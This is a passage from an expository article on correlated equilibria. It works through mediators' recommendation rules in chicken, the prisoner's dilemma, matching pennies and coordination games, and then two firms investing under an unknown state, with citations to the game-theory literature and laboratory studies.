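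Players earned less than they could have because they did not always follow the recommendations. They earned an average of £7.82 under the coin toss and £7.50 under the private rule, at 3 pence a point, or about 13.0 and 12.5 points a round. The mixed equilibrium would have given 13.25. Every outcome except dare/dare gives the pair an average of 14, so the whole shortfall from 14 comes from dare/dare, which neither rule ever recommended. It must have happened in about 8% of rounds under the coin toss and 12.5% under the private rule, compared with 6.25% in the mixed equilibrium. The experiment had no rounds without recommendations, so it cannot show whether these players would have done better without a mediator.

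In *(Re-) Inventing the Traffic Light*, Anufriev, Duffy and colleagues (2024) review other experiments and find that obedience also depends on how direct the recommendations are, how unequal the payoffs are, and whether players must commit to the mediator's rule as a whole. They also cite evidence that people may learn to correlate their actions without a mediator, so the independent play in Pittsburgh seems less likely to be general.

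### Can people design the recommendations?

In their own experiment, Anufriev and colleagues had 100 undergraduates at the University of California, Irvine, act as the mediator. The students wrote rules for computer players that would obey them only if doing so was in the players' interest. Using computer players removed distrust and concerns about fairness among the players, so the students only had to find a good rule.

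For each game, a student coloured each half of 24 balls either red or blue. The computer drew a ball at random and gave one half to each player as a recommendation. If either player would disobey even one recommendation, the student earned nothing for that colouring. Otherwise, the student earned the lower of the two players' average payoffs. Students had five attempts at each game, with feedback after each.

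One version of chicken paid 0 each for dare/dare, 5 each for chicken/chicken, and 6 and 2 for the one-sided outcomes. Daring gains 1 or loses 2, as it does with the payoffs at the start of this section, so the players would obey the same rules, and the best rule again puts 1/4 on each one-sided outcome and 1/2 on chicken/chicken. Within five attempts, 96% of students found a rule that the players would obey, and 30% found the best one. In the other version, where the best rule put 1/3 on each outcome other than dare/dare, the figures were 93% and 18%.

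In an earlier version of the paper, Anufriev, Duffy and colleagues (2023) describe how the students' rules changed between attempts. In both games the most common first attempt was to recommend chicken/chicken every time, which the computer players rejected. By the fifth attempt most rules were correlated equilibria. The best rule was the most common choice, and a fair coin toss between the one-sided outcomes was also popular. On average, the students by then recommended chicken/chicken less often than the computer players would have accepted.

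## Other two-by-two games with known payoffs

In chicken, a mediator can move both players' payoffs well above or below what they would earn by randomising independently. This is not possible in most two-by-two games.

### From chicken to the prisoner's dilemma

In the hawk-dove game, two players compete for a resource worth V. Two doves share it equally, a hawk takes all of it from a dove, and two hawks lose a total of C by fighting, which leaves each with (V − C)/2.

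Let V be 4. If C is 12, playing hawk instead of dove gains 2 against a dove (4 instead of 2) and loses 4 against a hawk (−4 instead of 0). The loss is twice the gain, as in Aumann's chicken, so players obey exactly the same rules. If C is only 2, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma:

| | Player 2 plays hawk | Player 2 plays dove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Player 1 plays hawk** | 1, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Player 1 plays dove** | 0, 4 | 2, 2 |

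Suppose the mediator recommends "dove" to player 1 and "hawk" to player 2 with probability x, and "dove" to both with probability y. Player 1 obeys "dove" if

2y ≥ x + 4y, which simplifies to x + 2y ≤ 0.

Probabilities cannot be negative, so x and y must both be zero. The same argument applies to player 2, so hawk/hawk is the only possible outcome. Hawk gives each player a higher payoff whatever the other does, so nothing the mediator reveals about one player can persuade the other to play dove.

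The players earn 2 between them, although two doves would earn 4. Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2012), in *On the Value of Correlation*, call the ratio of these totals the enforcement value, because it measures how much the players lose when a mediator can recommend actions but not enforce them. They use the prisoner's dilemma to show that this ratio has no upper limit, even in two-by-two games. In the hawk-dove version it is V/(V − C), which is 2 when C is 2 and 100 when C is 3.96.

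When C equals V, hawk and dove both earn zero against a hawk. Brandenburg and colleagues class this case with the prisoner's dilemma, but the tie gives the mediator more freedom. The players will follow any rule that never recommends dove to both players at once.

### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Let HT be the probability that the mediator recommends heads to player 1 and tails to player 2, and define HH, TH and TT in the same way.

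Player 1 obeys "heads" only if player 2 is at least as likely to show heads as tails, so HH ≥ HT. Likewise, she obeys "tails" only if TT ≥ TH. Player 2 wants the coins to differ, so he obeys "heads" only if TH ≥ HH and "tails" only if HT ≥ TT. Together these constraints form a loop:

HH ≥ HT ≥ TT ≥ TH ≥ HH.

The chain of inequalities starts and ends with the same probability, so all four probabilities equal 1/4. The mediator can recommend either action to each player, but the two recommendations must be independent and each action equally likely, so the players could produce the same outcomes without a mediator by each tossing a fair coin.

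In *Is having a unique equilibrium robust?*, Viossat (2009) proves that a game with only one correlated equilibrium still has only one after any sufficiently small change in its payoffs, so the results for these two games do not depend on the exact numbers. Viossat also shows that two-player zero-sum games, in which one player wins what the other loses, have a single correlated equilibrium except for special combinations of payoffs.

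*Structure of Extreme Correlated Equilibria* (Stein, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2014) studies larger versions of matching pennies. Each player picks a number from a list of n positive and n negative numbers, and player 2 pays player 1 the product. If each list contains just 1 and −1, this is the original game. In all these games, correlated equilibria give the same payoffs as Nash equilibria. The polytope of correlated equilibria has n⁴ vertices that are Nash equilibria, while its total number of vertices grows factorially with n.

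These extra vertices make no difference to expected payoffs. Either player can ignore the mediator and randomise so that his or her own number averages zero, which guarantees an expected payoff of zero. Neither will accept less, and in a zero-sum game neither can get more unless the other gets less. (An unknown state changes this, because the mediator can inform one player better than the other.)

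### Reducing a game to four numbers

To find out which games resemble chicken, call player 1's actions top and bottom, and player 2's actions left and right. Four payoff differences determine which recommendations the players will follow:

- α₁ is player 1's gain from top over bottom when player 2 goes left.
- α₂ is player 1's gain from top over bottom when player 2 goes right.
- β₁ is player 2's gain from left over right when player 1 plays top.
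- β₂ is player 2's gain from left over right when player 1 plays bottom.

Let TL be the probability that the mediator recommends top and left, and define TR, BL and BR similarly. Peeters and Potters (1999), in *On the Structure of the Set of Correlated Equilibria*, write the four obedience constraints as

- "top": α₁ TL + α₂ TR ≥ 0
- "bottom": α₁ BL + α₂ BR ≤ 0
- "left": β₁ TL + β₂ BL ≥ 0
- "right": β₁ TR + β₂ BR ≤ 0.

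A bonus for player 1 that depends only on player 2's action leaves all four payoff differences unchanged but changes what player 1 earns. Two games can therefore have the same equilibrium polytope but differently shaped payoff regions.

If we care only about which action is best in each situation, just the signs of the four numbers matter. Each can be positive, negative or zero, which gives 81 combinations, but many are the same game with the players or actions renamed. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) reduces them to 15 distinct games.

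### Why correlation requires two pure equilibria

Peeters and Potters measure correlation between the recommendations with the determinant

D = TL × BR − TR × BL.

D is zero exactly when the two recommendations are independent, so a correlated equilibrium with D = 0 is a Nash equilibrium. If D is positive, player 1 thinks "left" is more likely after hearing "top" than after hearing "bottom", and if D is negative, she thinks it is less likely.

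Take any distribution that satisfies the four constraints. Multiply the "top" constraint by BR and the "bottom" constraint by TR, then subtract the second from the first. The terms in α₂ cancel, which leaves

α₁ (TL × BR − TR × BL) ≥ 0, or α₁D ≥ 0.

Multiplying by BL and TL instead cancels the α₁ terms and gives α₂D ≤ 0. The same steps with player 2's constraints give β₁D ≥ 0 and β₂D ≤ 0.

Suppose D is positive. Then α₁ and β₁ are at least zero, so neither player gains by leaving top/left, and α₂ and β₂ are at most zero, so neither gains by leaving bottom/right. Top/left and bottom/right are therefore both pure Nash equilibria. If D is negative, the same reasoning shows that top/right and bottom/left are pure Nash equilibria.

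Correlated recommendations change what a player expects the other to do. If "top" comes with a higher chance of "left", player 1 will follow both of her recommendations only if top is at least as good as bottom against left, and bottom is at least as good as top against right. Player 2 will follow both of his only if left is at least as good as right against top, and right is at least as good as left against bottom. In matching pennies he has the opposite preferences, so he would not follow both of his recommendations under the correlation that would make player 1 follow hers.

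The prisoner's dilemma has one pure equilibrium and matching pennies has none, so the only correlated equilibrium of each game is its unique Nash equilibrium.

### The classification

If none of the four differences is zero, their signs can combine in 16 ways:

| Type of game | Sign patterns | Correlated equilibria |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one player has a dominant action | 12 | One point |
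| Competitive, like matching pennies | 2 | One point |
| Coordination or anticoordination, like chicken | 2 | Bipyramid with five vertices |

An action is dominant if it is best whatever the other player does. If player 1 has a dominant action, the mediator can recommend only that action to her, and player 2 plays his best response to it. The other two rows cover games without dominant actions, as classified by Calvó-Armengol. Swapping the names of one player's actions turns a coordination game into an anticoordination game, so the two differ only in labels.

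If all eight payoffs are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each sign pattern is equally likely. Only one game in eight then lets a mediator do anything the players could not do by themselves.

Peeters and Potters also show how to find the five vertices of a coordination game. Three are its Nash equilibria, two pure and one mixed. Each of the other two is the mixed equilibrium with one of the two mismatched pairs of actions removed and the remaining probabilities scaled to add up to 1. In chicken, removing dare/dare gives the helpful rule, and removing chicken/chicken gives the harmful one.

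The recipe works because removing an outcome affects only two of the four constraints. In the mixed equilibrium, both players are indifferent after every recommendation. If the mediator stops recommending bottom/left, player 1 knows after "bottom" that player 2 will play right, and player 2 knows after "left" that player 1 will play top, so both are willing to obey. After "top" and "right", the players' conjectures don't change, so they are still indifferent.

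Peeters and Potters show that the two extra vertices disappear if any of the four differences is zero. The mediator can then induce only mixtures of Nash equilibria.

### A coordination game

Peeters and Potters illustrate their result with this game:

| | Player 2 goes left | Player 2 goes right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Player 1 plays top** | 13, 4 | 9, −2 |
| **Player 1 plays bottom** | 6, −2 | 11, 2 |

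The payoff differences are α₁ = 7, α₂ = −2, β₁ = 6 and β₂ = −4, so top/left and bottom/right are both equilibria. In the mixed equilibrium, player 1 plays top with probability 4/10, which makes player 2 indifferent, and player 2 plays left with probability 2/9, which makes player 1 indifferent. Multiplying these probabilities gives the third row below, and the recipe gives the last two rows.

| Rule | TL | TR | BL | BR | Expected payoffs |
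| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always top/left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13, 4 |
| Always bottom/right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 11, 2 |
| Mixed equilibrium | 8/90 | 28/90 | 12/90 | 42/90 | 9.89, 0.40 |
| Never bottom/left | 8/78 | 28/78 | 0 | 42/78 | 10.49, 0.77 |
| Never top/right | 8/62 | 0 | 12/62 | 42/62 | 10.29, 1.48 |

The payoff region is a thin quadrilateral with corners at (13, 4), (10.29, 1.48), (9.89, 0.40) and (10.49, 0.77), with player 1's payoff listed first. Its area is about three times that of the triangle formed by the Nash payoffs. The pure equilibrium payoff (11, 2) lies inside the region, since player 2 can earn between 1.43 and 2.14 when player 1 earns 11.

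Unlike in chicken, the mixed equilibrium is a corner here, because it is the worst point in the region for both players.

Always recommending bottom/right is a vertex of the polytope, even though its payoffs, (11, 2), are inside the payoff region. A mediator that wants player 1 to play bottom as often as possible would choose this rule. A mediator that cares only about a weighted sum of the two payoffs would always do better with some other rule.

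Both players do best at top/left, so a mediator that wants to help them need only recommend it every time. The two extra vertices matter when the mediator has a less benevolent aim, such as minimising the average gap between the players' payoffs. The gap is 9 in both pure equilibria, 11 at top/right and 8 at bottom/left, so this mediator wants as much bottom/left as the players will accept. Its best rule never recommends top/right and lowers the average gap to 8.81. Both players then earn less than at top/left.

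### Corners and gains

The payoff region has four corners in this coordination game, as in chicken, and three in the crossing game. Calvó-Armengol showed that the region must have either three or four corners when the polytope has five vertices.

Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv (2026) note in *Extreme Equilibria* that no simple rule determines which Nash equilibria of a two-player game are corners of the payoff region. Barring ties, all of them are vertices of the polytope of correlated equilibria. With more players, a Nash equilibrium may not be a vertex. If three players each mix between two actions, all eight combinations of actions have positive probability. A vertex can give positive probability to at most seven, because the only constraints besides nonnegativity are the six obedience constraints and the requirement that probabilities add up to 1. The equilibrium is therefore a mixture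 of other correlated equilibria, and a mediator with almost any aim can improve on it.

Ashlagi and colleagues prove that in two-by-two games with no negative payoffs, the highest total payoff a mediator can induce in a correlated equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the highest total in any Nash equilibrium.

They show that this limit is tight with a family of games like chicken. Dare/dare gives both players 0, the one-sided outcomes give x to the player who dares and 1 to the other, and chicken/chicken gives each player x − 1. The best Nash equilibrium has a total payoff of x + 1. The best correlated equilibrium puts probability 1/3 on each outcome except dare/dare, for a total of 4x/3. The ratio is 10/9 when x is 5, and it approaches 4/3 as x grows. In Aumann's chicken it is 9/8. If either player has a third action, the ratio can be arbitrarily large.

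### What larger games allow

The polytope quickly becomes more complicated as players gain actions. When one player has two actions and the other has three, Brandenburg and colleagues find that, barring ties, the polytope is a single point, the familiar bipyramid, or a five-dimensional shape with 11 vertices. Draisma, Hoyer and Portakal's *On the dimensions of correlated equilibrium polytopes of generic games* (2026) gives a three-by-three game whose polytope has eight dimensions and 79 vertices.

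Draisma and colleagues also prove that part of the two-by-two pattern holds in games of any size, again barring ties. If we delete every action that the mediator can never recommend, the polytope of the remaining game either is a single point or has as many dimensions as its number of action combinations allows.

Payoffs are less constrained. Lehrer, Solan and Viossat (2010), in *Equilibrium payoffs of finite games*, ask which pairs of sets can be the Nash payoffs U and the correlated equilibrium payoffs P of the same two-player game. They prove that a suitable game exists if and only if

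- U is a finite, nonempty collection of rectangles, where a rectangle may be as thin as a segment or as small as a point,
- P is a convex polygon, which may also shrink to a segment or a point, and
- P contains U.

Rectangles appear because the Nash equilibria in which each player uses a given set of actions are interchangeable. Player 1's strategy from one of these equilibria also forms an equilibrium with player 2's strategy from another. In these equilibria, each player's payoff depends only on the other's strategy, so the two payoffs vary independently.

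A four-by-four game built by their method shows how far apart the two sets can be:

| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B | Player 2: C | Player 2: Out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Player 1: A** | 0, 0 | 11, 9 | 9, 11 | 0, 10 |
| **Player 1: B** | 9, 11 | 0, 0 | 11, 9 | 0, 10 |
| **Player 1: C** | 11, 9 | 9, 11 | 0, 0 | 0, 10 |
| **Player 1: Out** | 10, 0 | 10, 0 | 10, 0 | 1, 1 |

Write AB for the probability that the mediator recommends A to player 1 and B to player 2, and so on. When player 1 hears "A", she can switch to Out. Compared with obeying, this costs her 1 if player 2 plays B and gains her 1 if he plays C. It also gains her something if he plays A or Out. She therefore obeys only if AB ≥ AC. The corresponding constraints for the other recommendations complete a loop like the one in matching pennies:

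AB ≥ AC ≥ BC ≥ BA ≥ CA ≥ CB ≥ AB.

All six probabilities must be equal. Because none of the inequalities has any slack, the mediator also cannot recommend AA, BB or CC, or tell just one player to go Out. It can choose only how to divide the probability between Out/Out, which gives each player 1, and an even draw from the other six pairs, which gives each player 10 on average.

Out/Out is the only Nash equilibrium. The players cannot reproduce the even draw by randomising independently, because they would sometimes choose the same letter. A mediator can therefore raise both payoffs from 1 to 10. If 9, 10 and 11 were replaced with 999, 1,000 and 1,001, the mediator could raise both payoffs to 1,000.

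To prove the general theorem, Lehrer and colleagues first build a game with the required Nash payoffs whose only correlated equilibria are mixtures of its Nash equilibria. A two-by-two game is enough for two positive payoff pairs, (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂). They put the pairs at top/left and bottom/right, with (0, y₁) at top/right and (x₁, 0) at bottom/left. Player 1 then obeys "top" only if the mediator never recommends top/right, and player 2 obeys "left" only if it never recommends bottom/left. They then add a three-by-three block like the one above for each corner of the required polygon. Each block adds one new vertex to the polytope and no Nash equilibria.

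These constructions rely on ties between expected payoffs. In the four-by-four game, for example, a player who hears "A" under the even draw expects 10 from obeying and 10 from going Out. A tiny increase in the payoff from going Out would make the players disobey and leave the mediator powerless, while a tiny reduction would make them strictly prefer to obey. Lehrer and colleagues use such reductions to show that, when U is a finite set of points, some game comes as close as desired to the required U and P, and so does every game with nearly the same payoffs.

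## Two firms investing when the state is unknown

In the games with known payoffs, a player could learn only about the other player's action from a recommendation. When the players do not know the state, they can also learn about the state from their recommendations. A mediator can then persuade them to take actions they would refuse if they knew the state. How often it can do so depends partly on how it correlates its recommendations.

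Bergemann and Morris study this in a game between two firms that each decide whether to invest. The state is good or bad with equal probability. A firm that invests alone loses 1 in the bad state and earns x in the good state, where x is between 0 and 1. Each firm gets an extra e if both invest. With x equal to 0.55, a firm's payoffs are:

| | The other firm invests | The other firm does not invest |
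| --- | --- | --- |
| **Invest in the bad state** | −1 + e | −1 |
| **Invest in the good state** | 0.55 + e | 0.55 |
| **Do not invest** | 0 | 0 |

If e is positive, each firm's investment makes the other's more profitable, as when a hotel and a ferry line open on the same island. Economists call such actions strategic complements. If e is negative, the investments are strategic substitutes, as when two hotels open on the island. The mediator is a government that wants as much investment as possible in either state.

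### One firm at a time

When e is 0, neither firm cares what the other does, so the mediator can deal with each separately. Let b be the probability that a firm invests in the bad state and g the probability that it invests in the good state. The firm obeys "invest" if

½ × 0.55g − ½ × b ≥ 0, which simplifies to b ≤ 0.55g.

It obeys "don't invest" if investing after that recommendation would not be profitable on average:

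½ × 0.55(1 − g) − ½ × (1 − b) ≤ 0, which simplifies to b ≤ 0.45 + 0.55g.

Any rule that satisfies the first constraint also satisfies the second. The rules the firm obeys form a triangle when plotted with b on the horizontal axis and g on the vertical axis.

| Corner (b, g) | What the firm learns | Overall probability of investing | Firm's expected payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
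| (0, 1) | The state | 0.5 | 0.275 |
| (0.55, 1) | Something about the state | 0.775 | 0 |

At the third corner, the mediator recommends "invest" whenever the state is good and 55% of the time when it is bad. A firm that hears "invest" believes the state is good with probability 1/1.55, or about 0.645. Investing then earns 0.645 × 0.55 − 0.355 × 1 = 0 on average, so the firm is indifferent and obeys. It invests more than three-quarters of the time but earns no more than it would with no information.

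*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduced this single-player problem with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and initially believes that a defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. Without evidence the judge always acquits, and with complete evidence the judge convicts 30% of defendants. To maximize convictions, the prosecutor chooses an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Half of the incriminated defendants are then guilty, which is just enough for a conviction. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing that 70% of all defendants are innocent.

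The prosecutor and the government are both limited because a player's beliefs after hearing from a mediator must average to the prior. The firm's belief that the state is good must therefore average 0.5, and the firm invests only when that belief is at least 0.645. The mediator gets the most investment by making the belief either exactly 0.645 or 0, so that the firm invests with probability 0.5/0.645 = 0.775. If the belief after "invest" were above 0.645, or the belief after "don't invest" were above 0, the mediator could recommend investment more often.

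A later paper, *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016), applies the same reasoning to a regulator that wants to prevent a bank run. Suppose a depositor who stays with the bank earns 0.9 if it is solvent and loses 1 if it is insolvent. The regulator's best stress test passes every solvent bank and nine in ten insolvent ones.

### Adding the second firm

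If e is not 0, a firm must also consider how often the other firm invests at the same time. Let b₂ be the probability that both firms invest in the bad state, and g₂ the probability that both invest in the good state. We can consider only rules that treat the firms alike, so that b and g apply to each. If the firms obey some other rule, they will also obey it when the mediator secretly tosses a coin to assign their roles, and total investment stays the same.

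In the bad state, exactly one firm invests with probability 2(b − b₂), and neither invests with probability 1 − 2b + b₂. These probabilities cannot be negative, so b₂ is at most b and at least 2b − 1. If b exceeds 1/2, this lower bound is positive, so both firms must sometimes invest together.

A firm that obeys "invest" gets the extra e whenever the other firm hears "invest" too. Multiplying its expected payoff by 2 to remove the prior probabilities, we can write the first obedience constraint as

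0.55g − b + e(g₂ + b₂) ≥ 0.

A firm that disobeys "don't invest" gets the extra e only when the other firm alone was supposed to invest. The second constraint is

0.55(1 − g) − (1 − b) + e(g − g₂ + b − b₂) ≤ 0.

The second constraint again follows from the first as long as e is below 0.225. A firm that ignored the mediator and always invested would lose 0.225 on average, plus or minus whatever it got from the other firm's investment. With e below 0.225, it would lose money overall. If investing after "invest" does not lose money but always investing does, then investing after "don't invest" must lose money. The mediator therefore needs to satisfy only

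b ≤ 0.55g + e(g₂ + b₂).

### Complements

Let e be 0.1. Both firms should always invest in the good state, because this makes g and g₂ as large as possible and so allows the most investment in the bad state. With g and g₂ equal to 1, the constraint becomes

b ≤ 0.65 + 0.1b₂.

For any given b, the constraint is easiest to satisfy when b₂ is as large as possible. The mediator should therefore always give both firms the same recommendation, so that b₂ = b. This gives b = 0.65/0.9, or about 0.722. The mediator can use a public signal, because each firm already knows what the other was told.

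With a public signal, each firm invests only when the other does, so a firm that invests earns 0.65 in the good state and loses 0.9 in the bad state. The mediator's problem is then the one-firm problem with these payoffs in place of 0.55 and −1. In general, b = (x + e)/(1 − e).

Suppose instead that the mediator draws the two firms' recommendations independently given the state. Both firms then invest in the bad state with probability b², and the constraint becomes b ≤ 0.65 + 0.1b², so b can be at most about 0.699. If the mediator makes the firms invest together as rarely as possible, so that b₂ = 2b − 1, the highest b is 0.6875.

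The possible pairs (b, g) form a triangle as before, but its third corner is now (0.722, 1) instead of (0.55, 1). As e grows, this corner moves further to the right. It reaches (1, 1) when e is 0.225. From then on, both firms are willing to invest all the time without learning anything, provided that each expects the other to do so. (They may instead expect each other not to invest, a possibility that matters if the mediator cannot choose the equilibrium.)

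### Substitutes

Now let e be −0.1, so that each firm earns 0.1 less when both invest. If both always invest in the good state, the constraint becomes

b ≤ 0.45 − 0.1b₂.

Investing together now makes obedience less attractive, so the mediator should avoid it in the bad state. With b₂ equal to 0, b can be as high as 0.45. The best rule is:

| State | Both invest | Only firm 1 invests | Only firm 2 invests | Neither invests |
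| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 |

The mediator could also sometimes recommend investment to only one firm in the good state, but this would reduce investment in both states. If each firm stayed out with a small probability d while the other invested, g would fall by d and g₂ by 2d. The left side of the obedience constraint would lose 0.55d from forgone profit and gain only 0.2d from reduced overlap.

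A public signal does worse because it requires b₂ = b, which gives b = 0.45/1.1 ≈ 0.409. Independent recommendations in the bad state give b ≈ 0.431.

The best rule works only if the recommendations stay private. Ziegler (2023), in *Persuading an audience*, a laboratory study of this game, points out that if the firms could see both recommendations, they would recognise the bad state whenever only one of them was told to invest. That firm would then refuse. If both were told to invest, they would know that the state was good, so letting the firms see both recommendations would reveal the state.

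The set of possible pairs (b, g) for rules that treat the firms alike is now a quadrilateral with corners (0, 0), (0, 1), (0.45, 1) and (0.275, 0.5). At the last corner, exactly one firm invests in the good state. In the bad state, exactly one firm invests with probability 0.55, and otherwise neither does. Because the firms never invest together, they never incur the cost of 0.1, and this corner lies on the edge of the triangle for e = 0. The cost matters only when each firm invests more than half the time in the good state.

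### When the firms must overlap

The mediator can avoid joint investment in the bad state only if b is at most 1/2. When e is negative and b₂ is 0, the highest b that satisfies obedience is x + e, so the rule above works only if x + e is at most 1/2.

If x + e is greater than 1/2, the mediator should keep the overlap at its minimum, b₂ = 2b − 1. The constraint then becomes

b ≤ x + e + e(2b − 1), which simplifies to b ≤ x/(1 − 2e).

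For example, if x is 0.55 and e is −0.02, the highest b is about 0.529. In the bad state, both firms then invest about 6% of the time, and exactly one invests the rest of the time. When x + e is exactly 1/2, both formulas give b = 1/2.

The 2019 survey reverses this condition. Bergemann and Morris assume that x is greater than 1/2 and that the size of e is at most x − 1/2, and they recommend never having both firms invest in the bad state. Under their assumption, x + e is at least 1/2, so the probability their table gives for neither firm investing in the bad state, 1 − 2x − 2e, is zero or negative. It is −0.06 in the example just given. The same entry appears in their 2016 lecture slides, *Static Information Design*, where they assume that x is greater than 1/2 and e is close to 0. The mistake does not affect their main conclusion, because private signals that minimize overlap are still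 best when e is negative.

### How correlation changes obedience

The rules for the two values of e differ in how often both firms invest in the bad state, and therefore in how confident a firm must be about the state before it invests.

| e | Recommendations in the bad state | Each firm invests | Both invest | Probability of the good state after "invest" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | Identical (public) | 0.722 | 0.722 | 0.581 |
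| 0.1 | Independent | 0.699 | 0.488 | 0.589 |
| 0.1 | As little overlap as possible | 0.6875 | 0.375 | 0.593 |
| −0.1 | Identical (public) | 0.409 | 0.409 | 0.710 |
| −0.1 | Independent | 0.431 | 0.186 | 0.699 |
| −0.1 | No overlap | 0.45 | 0 | 0.690 |

Under all six rules, a firm that is told to invest is indifferent, because its expected gain in the good state equals its expected loss in the bad state. With complements, a firm's loss in the bad state falls from 1 to 0.9 if the other firm also invests. A firm will therefore invest even when it is less confident that the state is good, so the mediator can recommend "invest" more often in the bad state. With substitutes, the loss rises from 1 to 1.1 if the other firm also invests, so the mediator must recommend "invest" less often.

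The best rule for substitutes resembles the helpful rule in chicken. A firm told to invest believes that the other is investing with probability 0.69, while a firm told not to invest puts that probability at 0.82. The firms' investments are therefore negatively correlated. In chicken, the mediator's recommendations alone created this correlation. Here they must also offset the positive correlation that arises because both firms invest in the good state.

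As in the one-firm problem, under the best rules for both values of e, a firm that hears "invest" is indifferent between investing and not investing, and a firm that hears "don't invest" knows that the state is bad. The one-firm method of choosing how to spread a player's beliefs about the state is much harder to use with two firms, because each firm also has beliefs about what the other believes, and so on without end. The obedience constraints avoid this problem because they involve only actions and the state.

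Independent recommendations are never best in this game unless e is 0, when correlation makes no difference. The highest possible b rises steadily with the amount of overlap if e is positive and falls steadily if e is negative, so the mediator should choose as much overlap as possible in the first case and as little as possible in the second. Taneva (2019) proves a related result in *Information Design*. In a family of symmetric games with two actions and two states, private signals that are independent given the state are never strictly better than every alternative.

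This result does not extend to every game. The 2016 slides by Bergemann and Morris also cover firms that choose how much to produce without knowing the level of demand. Each firm wants its output to follow demand but to differ from its competitors' output. The firms earn most by sharing all their information if extra output barely lowers the price, and by sharing none if it lowers the price a lot. In between, they earn most when each firm gets a noisy signal of demand whose error is independent of the other firms' errors.

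### A mediator that needs only one investor

So far, the government has cared about correlation only because it affects obedience. If it instead wants at least one firm to invest, perhaps because an island needs one hotel, it has a reason to avoid having both firms invest together, even if their investments are complements.

Bergemann and Morris propose a rule under which both firms invest in the good state, and only one, chosen by a fair coin toss, invests in the bad state. The firms obey if 0.55 + e is at least 1/2, which holds when e is 0.1, so at least one firm always invests. With a public signal, neither firm would invest after learning that the state was bad, and the probability that at least one firm invests could not exceed 0.861.

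The rule fails when e is −0.1, because 0.45 is less than 1/2. The government then has to go back to the best rule for substitutes, under which one firm invests 90% of the time in the bad state and at least one firm invests 95% of the time overall.

### The payoff regions

A firm can guarantee itself 0 by never investing, so neither firm's expected payoff can be negative. The most a firm can earn depends on e.

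When e is 0.1, the best outcome for a firm is for both to invest in the good state and for itself to stay out in the bad state. This gives it ½ × 0.65 = 0.325. The payoff region therefore fits inside a square from 0 to 0.325 on each axis. It fills the square, because the mediator can induce all four corners:

| Expected payoffs (firm 1, firm 2) | In the good state | In the bad state |
| --- | --- | --- |
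| 0, 0 | Neither invests | Neither invests |
| 0.325, 0.325 | Both invest | Neither invests |
| 0.325, 0 | Both invest | Only firm 2 invests with probability 0.65; otherwise neither does |
| 0, 0.325 | Both invest | Only firm 1 invests with probability 0.65; otherwise neither does |

To produce the outcome in the third row, the mediator tells firm 1 the state and gives firm 2 only partial information. Firm 2 earns 0.65 in the good state and loses 1 with probability 0.65 in the bad state, so it breaks even and obeys. The mediator cannot leave firm 2 uninformed, because firm 1 needs firm 2 to invest in the good state. By varying how often it tells firm 2 to invest in the bad state, the mediator can give firm 2 any payoff from 0 to 0.325 without affecting firm 1.

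When e is −0.1, a firm does best by investing alone in the good state, which gives it ½ × 0.55 = 0.275. The other firm then gets nothing. If both invest in the good state, each gets ½ × 0.45 = 0.225. Investment in the bad state can only reduce payoffs, so the region cannot extend beyond the line segments that join (0.275, 0) to (0.225, 0.225) and (0.225, 0.225) to (0, 0.275). It is a quadrilateral with these corners:

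| Expected payoffs (firm 1, firm 2) | In the good state | In the bad state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | Neither invests | Neither invests |
| 0.275, 0 | Only firm 1 invests | Neither invests |
| 0, 0.275 | Only firm 2 invests | Neither invests |
| 0.225, 0.225 | Both invest | Neither invests |

In the second row, the mediator tells firm 1 the state and tells firm 2 nothing. Firm 2 stays out because investing would earn 0.45 in the good state and lose 1 in the bad state. Firm 1 prefers firm 2 to be uninformed when their investments are substitutes and partly informed when the investments are complements.

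When e is 0, the region is a square from 0 to 0.275 on each axis, because the mediator can inform each firm without affecting the other. A positive e makes this square larger, while a negative e cuts off its upper right corner.

In all these cases, the rule that produces the most investment gives each firm a payoff of 0, the same as it would get with no information. A mediator that cared only about the firms' total profit would reveal the state, which gives them a combined payoff of 0.65 when e is 0.1 and 0.45 when e is −0.1.

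If investing together reduced each firm's profit enough, full disclosure would no longer give the highest total. In the good state, two firms that invest earn 2 × (0.55 + e) in total, while a firm that invests alone earns 0.55. The lone firm earns more than the two combined when e is below −0.275, and the mediator can then raise total profit by informing only one firm. Smolin and Yamashita (2026) reach a similar conclusion about fundraising in *Information Design in Smooth Games*. In their model, several investors choose how much to put into a project of uncertain quality, and informing exactly one of them maximises the project's expected return. With full disclosure or none, returns disappear as the number of investors grows.

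### When misleading the firms helps them

With one player, a mediator that shares the player's goals should always reveal everything it knows. Bergemann and Morris show that this can fail with two players. They suppose that each firm also gains z whenever the other invests, even if it doesn't invest. For example, one firm's new road might bring customers to both.

A firm cannot affect whether it receives z, so the obedience constraints stay the same, but its total payoff now depends on z. When e is 0.1 and both firms know the state, each earns 0.325 from its own decisions and 0.5z from the other's investment. Under the best public signal, each earns 0 from its own decisions and 0.861z from the other's investment. The public signal gives the larger total if z is greater than 0.9. A mediator that wants to help both firms should then encourage them to invest 72.2% of the time when the state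 is bad.

When z is greater than 0.9, the bad state is a prisoner's dilemma, so no mediator could persuade either firm to invest there if the firms knew the state. Because they don't know it, the mediator can use the profits from investing in the good state to make obedience worthwhile overall. When z is 1, each firm earns 0.861 under the public signal and 0.825 when it knows the state.

### The game in the laboratory

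Ziegler tested whether people respond to public and private signals in this way. The first experiment took place online, with 432 participants recruited in Amsterdam and Munich. In pairs, they played workers choosing whether to work on a project that might be easy (the good state) or difficult. A computer sent the recommendations according to a rule that both participants knew.

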